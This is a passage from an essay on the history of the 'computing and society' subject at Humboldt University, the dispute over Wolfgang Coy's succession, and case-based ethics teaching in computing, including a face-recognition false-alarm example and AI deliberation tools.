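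Coy accepted half of the objection. He wanted every practical course to include applications and their contexts, because only then would students regard them as a normal part of the job. But he thought the wish for such all-round teaching ignored the division of labour that complex problems had made unavoidable. IuG had to cover information law, the old and the new economy, working life in computing, the intellectual and cultural foundations of the field, professional ethics, and the politics of globalisation. A database lecturer could usefully mention some of this at the right moment, but students also needed to study these topics in their own context and with their own logic, taught by someone who had time to master them. Coy did not make the comparison, but departments also teach mathematics separately, even though nearly every computing course applies it.

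The reply shows convincingly that a department needs specialists, but not why they should be computer scientists. Information law, for example, could be taught by a law faculty, which would probably teach it better than computer scientists would.

The software engineer Lutz Prechelt suggests an answer in his lecture course at the Free University of Berlin, *Auswirkungen der Informatik* ("Effects of Computing"). He uses the example of David Parnas, a software engineer who advised the Pentagon on Reagan's missile defence and then campaigned against it. Parnas argued that nobody could specify the software exactly, test it under real conditions or improve it during use, and that it might therefore start a world war. All his reasons were technical, and Prechelt remarks that Parnas had to be an outstanding engineer to see them so clearly. A lawyer or sociologist would have struggled to do so. Parnas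 also needed what Prechelt calls orientation knowledge, an understanding of aims and effects, to connect these reasons with the outside world.

This supports Coy's view that someone inside computing should reflect on the discipline as a whole. It doesn't require a professor who does nothing else, and Coy still lacked the theory that such a professor might have built on. He ended *The Contest of Faculties* by asking where to find a general theoretical framework for computer science.

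Coy wanted both a separate subject and more attention to context everywhere else, but money is also limited, and a department with a fixed number of posts has to weigh an IuG professor against one in, say, computer security. To support his case, he had his own good experience but no comparison of graduates who had taken a separate course with those who had not. A separate chair is also more vulnerable than teaching spread over many courses, because a single appointment can change its direction. Humboldt University made such an appointment when Coy retired.

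### The succession of 2012 and 2013

Around the end of 2011, the university set up a committee to find Coy's successor. The post was renamed "computing and society and didactics of computing", didactics being the study of how to teach a subject. *Was war denn nochmal IuG?* ("What Was IuG Again?"; Rehak, 2012) made the committee's work public. Its subtitle described it as an interim report on the abolition of the subject. Rainer Rehak had studied computing at Humboldt and worked as a student assistant at Coy's chair, so he was not a neutral observer.

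The institute had twice invited the public to talks by outside speakers, each of whom gave a trial lesson and a specialist lecture. Three of them came back for a second round, and Rehak inferred that they were the committee's favourites. He described them as follows:

| Candidate | Field, according to Rehak | Rehak's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Alke Martens | Didactics of computing, e-learning, learning through games | Much experience in didactics, no background in IuG |
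| Niels Pinkwart | Intelligent tutoring systems, computer support for learning in groups | Not IuG, and only distantly related to didactics |
| Jochen Koubek | Computing and the information society, digital media, law, didactics | Very good record in both fields |

Rehak left out that Koubek had taught with Coy, who named him as a co-teacher for the summer of 2001. A former assistant of Coy's was therefore recommending a former colleague of Coy's, though this doesn't make the assessment wrong.

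FIfF, on whose advisory board Coy sat, followed on 22 December with a statement to the university's president and to Sandra Scheeres, the Berlin senator who had to decide on the appointment. FIfF (2013) said it had received tips that the chair would go to someone from outside the field or with only a marginal connection to it. It also declared that intelligent tutoring systems, programs that adapt their teaching to the individual learner, could not meet the challenges of education, and it called the belief that they could a gross misunderstanding of didactics. The statement named nobody, but readers of Rehak's article could easily have worked out who was meant.

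Pinkwart got the chair. In the preface to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Jahresbericht 2013* (2013), the computing institute's annual report, managing director Ulf Leser introduced him as an expert in computer-supported learning and human-computer interaction but did not explain the choice. German appointment committees deliberate in confidence, and the university does not seem to have published its reasons or answered its critics.

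According to the preface, nearly the whole first generation of professors was due to retire within about ten years, and the institute was using the turnover to refocus its research and find new partners in other disciplines. New enrolments had more than doubled in two years, to over 400, while the state's money for teaching staff was falling. Leser measured success by outside funding, graduates and doctorates. The institute therefore had reason to want a productive researcher who could also train teachers, though it is a guess that the committee reasoned this way.

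The dispute was about what counts as IuG. Rehak listed a dozen core topics, from the history of computing and military technology to long-term archiving, and he included didactics. A specialist in learning technology can fairly claim to cover part of a field defined that broadly. FIfF saw this danger and insisted that IuG was more than a loose collection of topics such as human-machine interaction, interface design and data protection. Its real task, FIfF argued, was to enable everyone affected by a technology to understand and judge it. By this standard the critics had a point, since human-computer interaction was one of the two fields for which Leser praised the new professor. But the chair's name had included education since 1996, and the chair had always trained teachers. The university had shifted the balance between the chair's two duties without abolishing either.

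The institute's annual reports show the shift. Coy's group still had a chapter in Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Jahresbericht 2011* (2012). *Jahresbericht 2012* (2012) has no such chapter, although it lists Coy among the professors. The group returned a year later under Pinkwart, and the table of contents now put didactics before computing and society.

### What became of the subject

According to Rehak, the two other large Berlin universities, the Free University and the Technical University, had already closed their IuG chairs by the time of the dispute. Stefan Hügel recalled the hopeful mood of the early 1990s, when one university after another founded such chairs, in the editorial of the issue that carried Rehak's article, FIfF-Kommunikation's *Informatik und Gesellschaft in …* (2012). He wrote that many had since disappeared or changed their purpose. Rehak named the Berlin universities,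 but the scale of the wider decline is uncertain because both writers belonged to FIfF and neither gave figures.

Teaching in the subject sometimes continued after a chair ended. Prechelt's slides from 2023 show a full lecture course at the Free University that covers many of the same topics as Coy's work. Like Coy, he rejects Dijkstra's firewall between correctness and pleasantness, on the practical ground that people seldom know enough to write an exact specification before they have a system that satisfies them. Most of the exercises have no single solution, and students are meant to understand them fully only through discussion.

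The course also bears on the dispute over whether IuG should be a separate subject. On one slide, Prechelt divides the work as Coy did, assigning orientation knowledge to "this lecture" and technical knowledge to "the rest of the degree". But Prechelt is a software engineer, so teaching such a course evidently doesn't require an IuG chair. Teaching it without one does limit the course, however. He draws on nine other disciplines, among them law, economics and sociology, warns students that he mostly has to simplify them heavily, and treats only selected areas as examples. Coy would have recognised the problem, although his own subject was also meant to be incomplete.

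Bremen, which never relied as much on a single chair, kept one compulsory course through its reforms. Requiring a course in the examination rules may protect a subject better than a professorship does, because the department has to find someone to teach it even when a professor retires. But the requirement protects only teaching, and research like the work Coy's group did with historians and media theorists needs paid researchers.

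The chair still exists at Humboldt University, now under the name "didactics of computing / computing and society". On the Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin website, the group describes its main interests as digital media and technologies that support learning, cooperation, communication and social interaction. It offers courses on teaching computing, human-computer interaction and social media. This work is much closer to Pinkwart's field than to Coy's, as Rehak had feared, though it still includes social questions. Pinkwart also leads research on education in the digital society at the Weizenbaum Institute, according to the Weizenbaum-Institut's *Prof. Dr. Nils Pinkwart*.

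Pinkwart has been the university's vice president for academic affairs since October 2021 (Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin, *Prof. Dr. Niels Pinkwart*). Gergana Vladova has stood in for him as a guest professor since July 2024 (Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin, *Prof. Dr. Vladova tritt Gastprofessur am Institut an*, 2024), and the group's page lists her in that role (Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin, *Team*). A temporary professor is in a weak position to rebuild a research programme, whatever her interests.

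The GI has meanwhile asked for new chairs in a different subject, the university-level didactics of computing. In a policy brief on university teaching, published on 18 November 2026 and summarised in *GI fordert stärkere Förderung der Hochschuldidaktik der Informatik*, it also called for centres of expertise, compulsory training for lecturers and more credit for good teaching in appointments. It wants these changes because AI systems can now write working programs, so examiners can learn less and less from a finished program about what a student can do. Jan Vahrenhold, the speaker of its division on education, said that students must understand how computing works and evaluate solutions critically instead of merely operating tools.

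Coy complained in 2001 that computing courses taught formal technique and neglected judgement, and AI has made that complaint more pressing. The judgement Vahrenhold described is mainly about whether a solution is good, but Coy also wanted students to ask whose problem it solves and who has to live with the result. The GI's five recommendations do not include a chair devoted to those questions.

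## Teaching ethics through the discussion of cases, 2009 to today

In his Weizenbaum Medal speech of September 2018, Coy said he had wondered for years how to teach a subject as abstract as the GI's ethical guidelines seem to be. He attributed the difficulty to the way computing students learn to argue.

### Proof as a monologue

Computing took its idea of a good argument from mathematics. Coy traced that idea from Euclid, who derived geometry from a few axioms, to the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who hoped that two people in a dispute would one day calculate who was right. Coy called this thinking monological. A person can prove a theorem alone, whatever anyone else is thinking. In an ethical conflict, people disagree but share an interest in a solution, so they have to talk. Anyone who tries to settle such a conflict alone, he said, will take shortcuts, see too little and make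 mistakes.

The contrast is a little too sharp. Mathematicians discuss their ideas all the time, and colleagues find gaps in proofs that the author thought complete. But a correct proof holds no matter who reads it, and no argument of that kind will settle how a hospital should weigh quick access to patients' files against privacy. Students also get more practice in talking than the contrast suggests, since, as Coy conceded, people who work on a project together have to speak to each other. He was more worried about seminars, where students learn to repeat a difficult text so well that nobody wants to contradict them.

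Coy first looked for a different model to Paul Lorenzen, a German mathematician who recast proof as a game in which one player asserts a statement and the other attacks it. If the statement is "A and B", for instance, the attacker may pick either half and demand a defence. The statement is logically valid if its defender can win against every attack. Coy welcomed this as a step towards dialogue but thought it stayed abstract, because Lorenzen was arguing with himself. The rules fix every permitted move, so one logician can play both sides.

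The philosopher Jürgen Habermas described dialogue as the way people of good will reach an understanding. Coy borrowed a rule from him that Lorenzen's game does not need: speakers must disclose their interests, or at least answer truthfully when asked.

The practical side came from critical thinking, a teaching tradition in the United States, Britain and Scandinavia that trains students to reason soundly while staying open to other people's arguments. Coy named Edward Glaser, who wrote up his experiments at Columbia University in 1941, as one of its inventors and credited him with asking how to put dialectical thinking to practical use. He also linked Glaser to the Frankfurt School, whose members were in exile in New York, but gave no evidence for the link. Coy kept logic as a minimum standard, so participants can't win by contradicting themselves or inventing "alternative facts".

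### The method and its authors

Three or four people receive a one-page description of a conflict and have to decide whether someone should act on it, and how. They outline the problem, describe the case openly, discuss it and sum up. They are supposed to reach a consensus, which ideally leads them to act together.

In Coy's experience, people discussing a case begin by saying that everything is clear. Then somebody asks one of them to explain what is clear, a second person objects that the explanation is wrong, and the others join in. He once discussed such a "clear" case in a group that included the GI's president, and they needed 45 minutes to find out what it was about. By then they had understood something, though they still had no solution.

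An article in FIfF's journal describes a similar experience in Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert body that advised the federal government. Its members agreed very quickly on general principles and found out how much they still had to discuss only when they looked at details, where concrete scenarios helped them. This is a good reason to teach with cases, since students who discuss only principles may never discover that they disagree.

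Coy said that Debora Weber-Wulff, a professor of media computing at the HTW Berlin, had pushed the GI's specialist group on computing and ethics to take up the method. She led the group from 2005 to 2011 and was its deputy speaker until 2019. In 2009 she published a first book of cases, *Gewissensbisse* ("Pangs of Conscience"), with Coy, Christina Class, Constanze Kurz and David Zellhöfer. That August the five started a column in *Informatik-Spektrum* called *Gewissensbits*, a pun on the book's title.

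The column's website, Gewissensbits, lists the cases up to July 2026 and nearly all their authors. Coy is listed as an author of six, the last from 2018, and Weber-Wulff of more than thirty. The column moved to *.inf*, the magazine of the Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI), in 2023, and now regularly covers artificial intelligence. The GI's *inf14 ist veröffentlicht mit neuem Gewissensbits und weiteren Beiträgen* summarises the July 2026 case, in which an effort to close security holes early sends customer data and source code to outside AI systems without anyone's permission.

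A second book, *Gewissensbisse*, followed in 2023. In it, Class, Coy and colleagues collected fifty cases, each with a list of questions but no answers. They hold that no algorithm exists for ethical problems, because people produce the insight in discussion rather than discover an existing result. They add that this doesn't make every answer a good one, and they take human dignity as the common basis. Teachers still get little help in telling a good discussion from a poor one when the poor one also respects dignity and contains no false statements.

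The editors recommend that schools set aside at least ninety minutes for a short introduction, fifteen to twenty minutes of reading, a good half hour of discussion in groups of three to five, and a poster from each group. The half hour is tight, because the GI's president and his colleagues needed longer just to establish what their case was. University teachers can also assign each group a character, so that the group first discusses the case from that person's point of view.

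### Face recognition at the airport

One case in the book, *Statistische Irrungen* ("Statistical Errors") by Class and Stefan Ullrich, first appeared in 2019 and deals with an automated decision system. Its main character, Alex, develops face-recognition software for the federal police. The software compares camera images of every passenger at an airport's security check with photographs of wanted people. A match sets off the ordinary metal alarm, and a camera takes a second, better picture during the search that follows. If that picture also matches, officers lead the passenger to a side room and check their identity.

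The company tests the system for two months at a small airport, with actors in the role of wanted people:

| Who passed the check | Number of checks | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors playing wanted people | 1,500 | 8 missed | 0.53% |
| Passengers | 163,847 | 183 wrongly flagged | 0.11% |

It then tells the press about an error rate of 0.11 percent. Alex's friend Vera, who teaches mathematics and history, thinks this is far too high for a large airport, but he doesn't want to hear it and explains his algorithm instead. Some months later the system flags Alex himself. He waits eight minutes for the officer who knows how to use it, and she then searches his luggage. He will probably miss his flight. She tells him that this happens to a few dozen people a day.

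A group of four could easily disagree about what the case is about. One person may focus on compensation for Alex, another on a misleading press release, and a third may object to any face recognition at airports. The fourth might notice that the alarm makes passengers believe the detector has found metal when the software has matched their face. This deception is not in any of the printed questions, so the group has to find it without help.

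The participants then disclose their own interests, since Coy's rule applies to the people in the room. A participant whose employer sells such cameras should say so, and another may want to mention that officers often pull him aside because he looks foreign. The characters' interests are easy to list: the company wants to sell its product, the police want to find suspects, and Alex is proud of his work.

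Part of the discussion is arithmetic, which leaves the group nothing to negotiate. In the test, 1,492 of 1,675 alarms were correct, or 89 percent, because roughly one check in a hundred involved an actor. Suppose a large terminal handles 30,000 passengers a day and one of them is wanted. The software will very probably flag that person, but also about 33 innocent people, so only 3 percent of its alarms will be correct. The error rates are the same in both calculations, and only the share of wanted people has changed. The company's figure is accurate, but the public can learn little from it about what will happen at the airport.

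Alex has the technical knowledge that Article 1 of the GI's guidelines requires, but he brushes aside the interests of the people his system affects, which Article 2 requires him to understand. Under Article 11, he should also work towards giving passengers a say, since the system monitors them, but nobody in the story does this.

The guidelines do not specify how many innocent people the police may detain to find one suspect, or whether that number differs between a suspected murderer and a suspected shoplifter. They also leave open what Alex should do if the company refuses to correct its figure. Article 9 allows him to inform the public in justified exceptional cases, and the group has to judge whether this is one.

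In its summary, the group might agree that the company should publish the expected number of false alarms per day, that the police should train enough officers, and that Alex should raise both points with his manager. The group might still disagree about whether the system should operate at all.

### Consensus and power

The search for consensus tends to suit those who are happy with things as they are, because nothing changes without agreement. Powerful participants can also use an agreement as cover, as in another case in the book, *Smoke & Mirrors* by Ullrich and Rainer Rehak. Hannah, an expert critical of the industry, joins an initiative on the ethics of artificial intelligence that meets every few months in a castle. After two years, all the participants sign a handsome but vague document. The organisers use it to campaign for voluntary self-regulation, which Hannah opposes and which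 nobody had mentioned at the start. Meanwhile, her fellow activists have been taking part in official consultations on legislation.

Coy's rule on interests would have helped Hannah, since the organisers would have had to reveal the campaign before she signed anything. The rule does less for an employee who argues with her boss, because the boss still decides even if both are open about what they want. Habermas's condition of good will doesn't remove this difference in power, and Class and colleagues themselves say that such conversations are hardly possible in very competitive surroundings.

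A discussion can be worth having even if it ends without agreement. Coy wanted groups to find a consensus, but he also said his own group had understood something before it had any solution. For Class and colleagues, discovering that other people judge the same facts quite differently is an essential part of the learning. Ending without agreement works well in a classroom, where students can leave a question open. But a company has to release the product or hold it back, and if its staff can't agree, the person with the most authority decides.

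### Evidence from teaching

The most direct evidence comes from Kunau and Kienle's course in Dortmund, which uses formats that require students to participate actively and current topics that also appeal to them emotionally. In a qualitative evaluation, Kunau and Kienle found that students liked the format and the content, and they concluded from the students' contributions that the course had met its aims. Seven semesters of the course show that a department can sustain such teaching. But a qualitative evaluation by the course's designers can't establish whether students learned more than they would have from lectures.

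A seminar at the Technical University of Munich that uses the cases has twelve places and has drawn up to 350 applicants, according to Class and colleagues. Interest appears strong, but a method based on small groups can reach few students. Assessing discussion is also difficult. In Kleinen's *Case Studies of Ethical Questions*, an exercise at the HTW Berlin, groups of three or four discuss a scenario and present it to the class, but each student then hands in an individual reflection on how the guidelines apply.

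Research from North America and elsewhere covers many kinds of ethics teaching, so it is only indirect evidence about Coy's method. *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) reports a survey that compared people with and without training in computing ethics. Those with training were more confident that they could do something about ethical problems (a regression coefficient of 0.30) and that institutions would respond (0.27). They valued ethics training slightly more (0.11). They also scored higher on techno-solutionism, the belief that technology can fix social problems (0.17), which Coy did not want to encourage. The survey found no significant difference in how much the two groups valued the perspectives of marginalised people. These are associations, and people who already cared about ethics may have been more likely to take a course.

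It is harder to find out whether the teaching affects what graduates do. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of how computing students in Canada and the United States look for jobs, reviews earlier evaluations. In one, first-year students improved after an ethics module in a technical course, and in another, 85 percent agreed that a guest lecture had increased their interest in moral issues. But according to the study, it is difficult to evaluate whether students will use what they have learned. The study also warns that employers who reward only technical skill teach students that ethics is unnecessary.

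It is uncertain whether ethics teaching carries over even from one course to the next. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) argues for teaching ethics in theoretical computer science, but notes that, as far as its authors know, nobody has tested whether students who receive such teaching reason ethically in later technical courses.

Coy can fairly reply that he promised understanding, not good conduct. But he also wanted discussion to end in joint action, and a graduate who understands a conflict may still keep quiet to protect a job. Class and colleagues suggest also using the cases in companies, at staff meetings or in reading groups. This would at least bring together colleagues who could support each other later. It would also return the discussion to the setting where differences of power are greatest.

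### Machines that argue and mediate

Near the end of his speech, Coy mentioned a system he had come across the week before. It extracted arguments from a search engine and arranged them around controversial positions, so that users could see the whole debate. He called the idea sick and said it would not work.

This was wrong as a forecast of what machines can do. Language models can now set out the arguments on both sides of almost any public dispute, and they can mediate. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind presented the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Coy had drawn on. Participants write down their opinions, and the system drafts a group statement and revises it in response to their criticism. *Habermolt* (2026) reports that participants in a large British study rated its statements above those of human mediators. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) pairs this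 study with a less favourable one, in which 1,850 Germans assessed how useful AI would be for various tasks in a deliberation, so people may distrust an AI mediator even if it does its job well.

Coy also claimed that people learn to understand ethical conflicts only by discussing them. The British result does not test this claim, because the ratings show that participants liked a statement, not that they had learned to understand their opponents. The system looks for "common ground", which *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. That may be enough for a joint decision. According to the same paper, such a system could instead set out where a group agrees and differs, which would be useful to a group that cannot reach a consensus.

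*Habermolt* goes further and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because reading, writing and returning to a debate takes a lot of attention. This could help citizens with hundreds of opinions to consider, but it would remove the exercise for students. The GI's president and his colleagues learned something by spending 45 minutes on a case they had thought clear. *Dynamite* (2025) describes a tool closer to Coy's purpose. Students discuss a case in small groups as usual, and the AI helps the teacher turn their points into slides for the debriefing.

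A student can also discuss a case alone with a language model. Hauser, Tanner and colleagues (2026), in *Verantwortungsvoll entscheiden im Zeitalter von Digitalisierung und Künstlicher Intelligenz*, present an AI-supported dialogue system for responsible decisions. A model can easily play the second person in Coy's group, who objects that somebody has overlooked something, so students no longer need another person to contradict them. But students don't have to work with the model afterwards, whereas they would have to work with a human colleague, who could also lose a job if the group decides to speak out. Students may need practice with people who have something at stake, or an hour with a good model may prepare them just as well. A teacher could test this by giving the same case to groups of four and to students working alone with a model, then watching how both handle a new conflict with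 other people.
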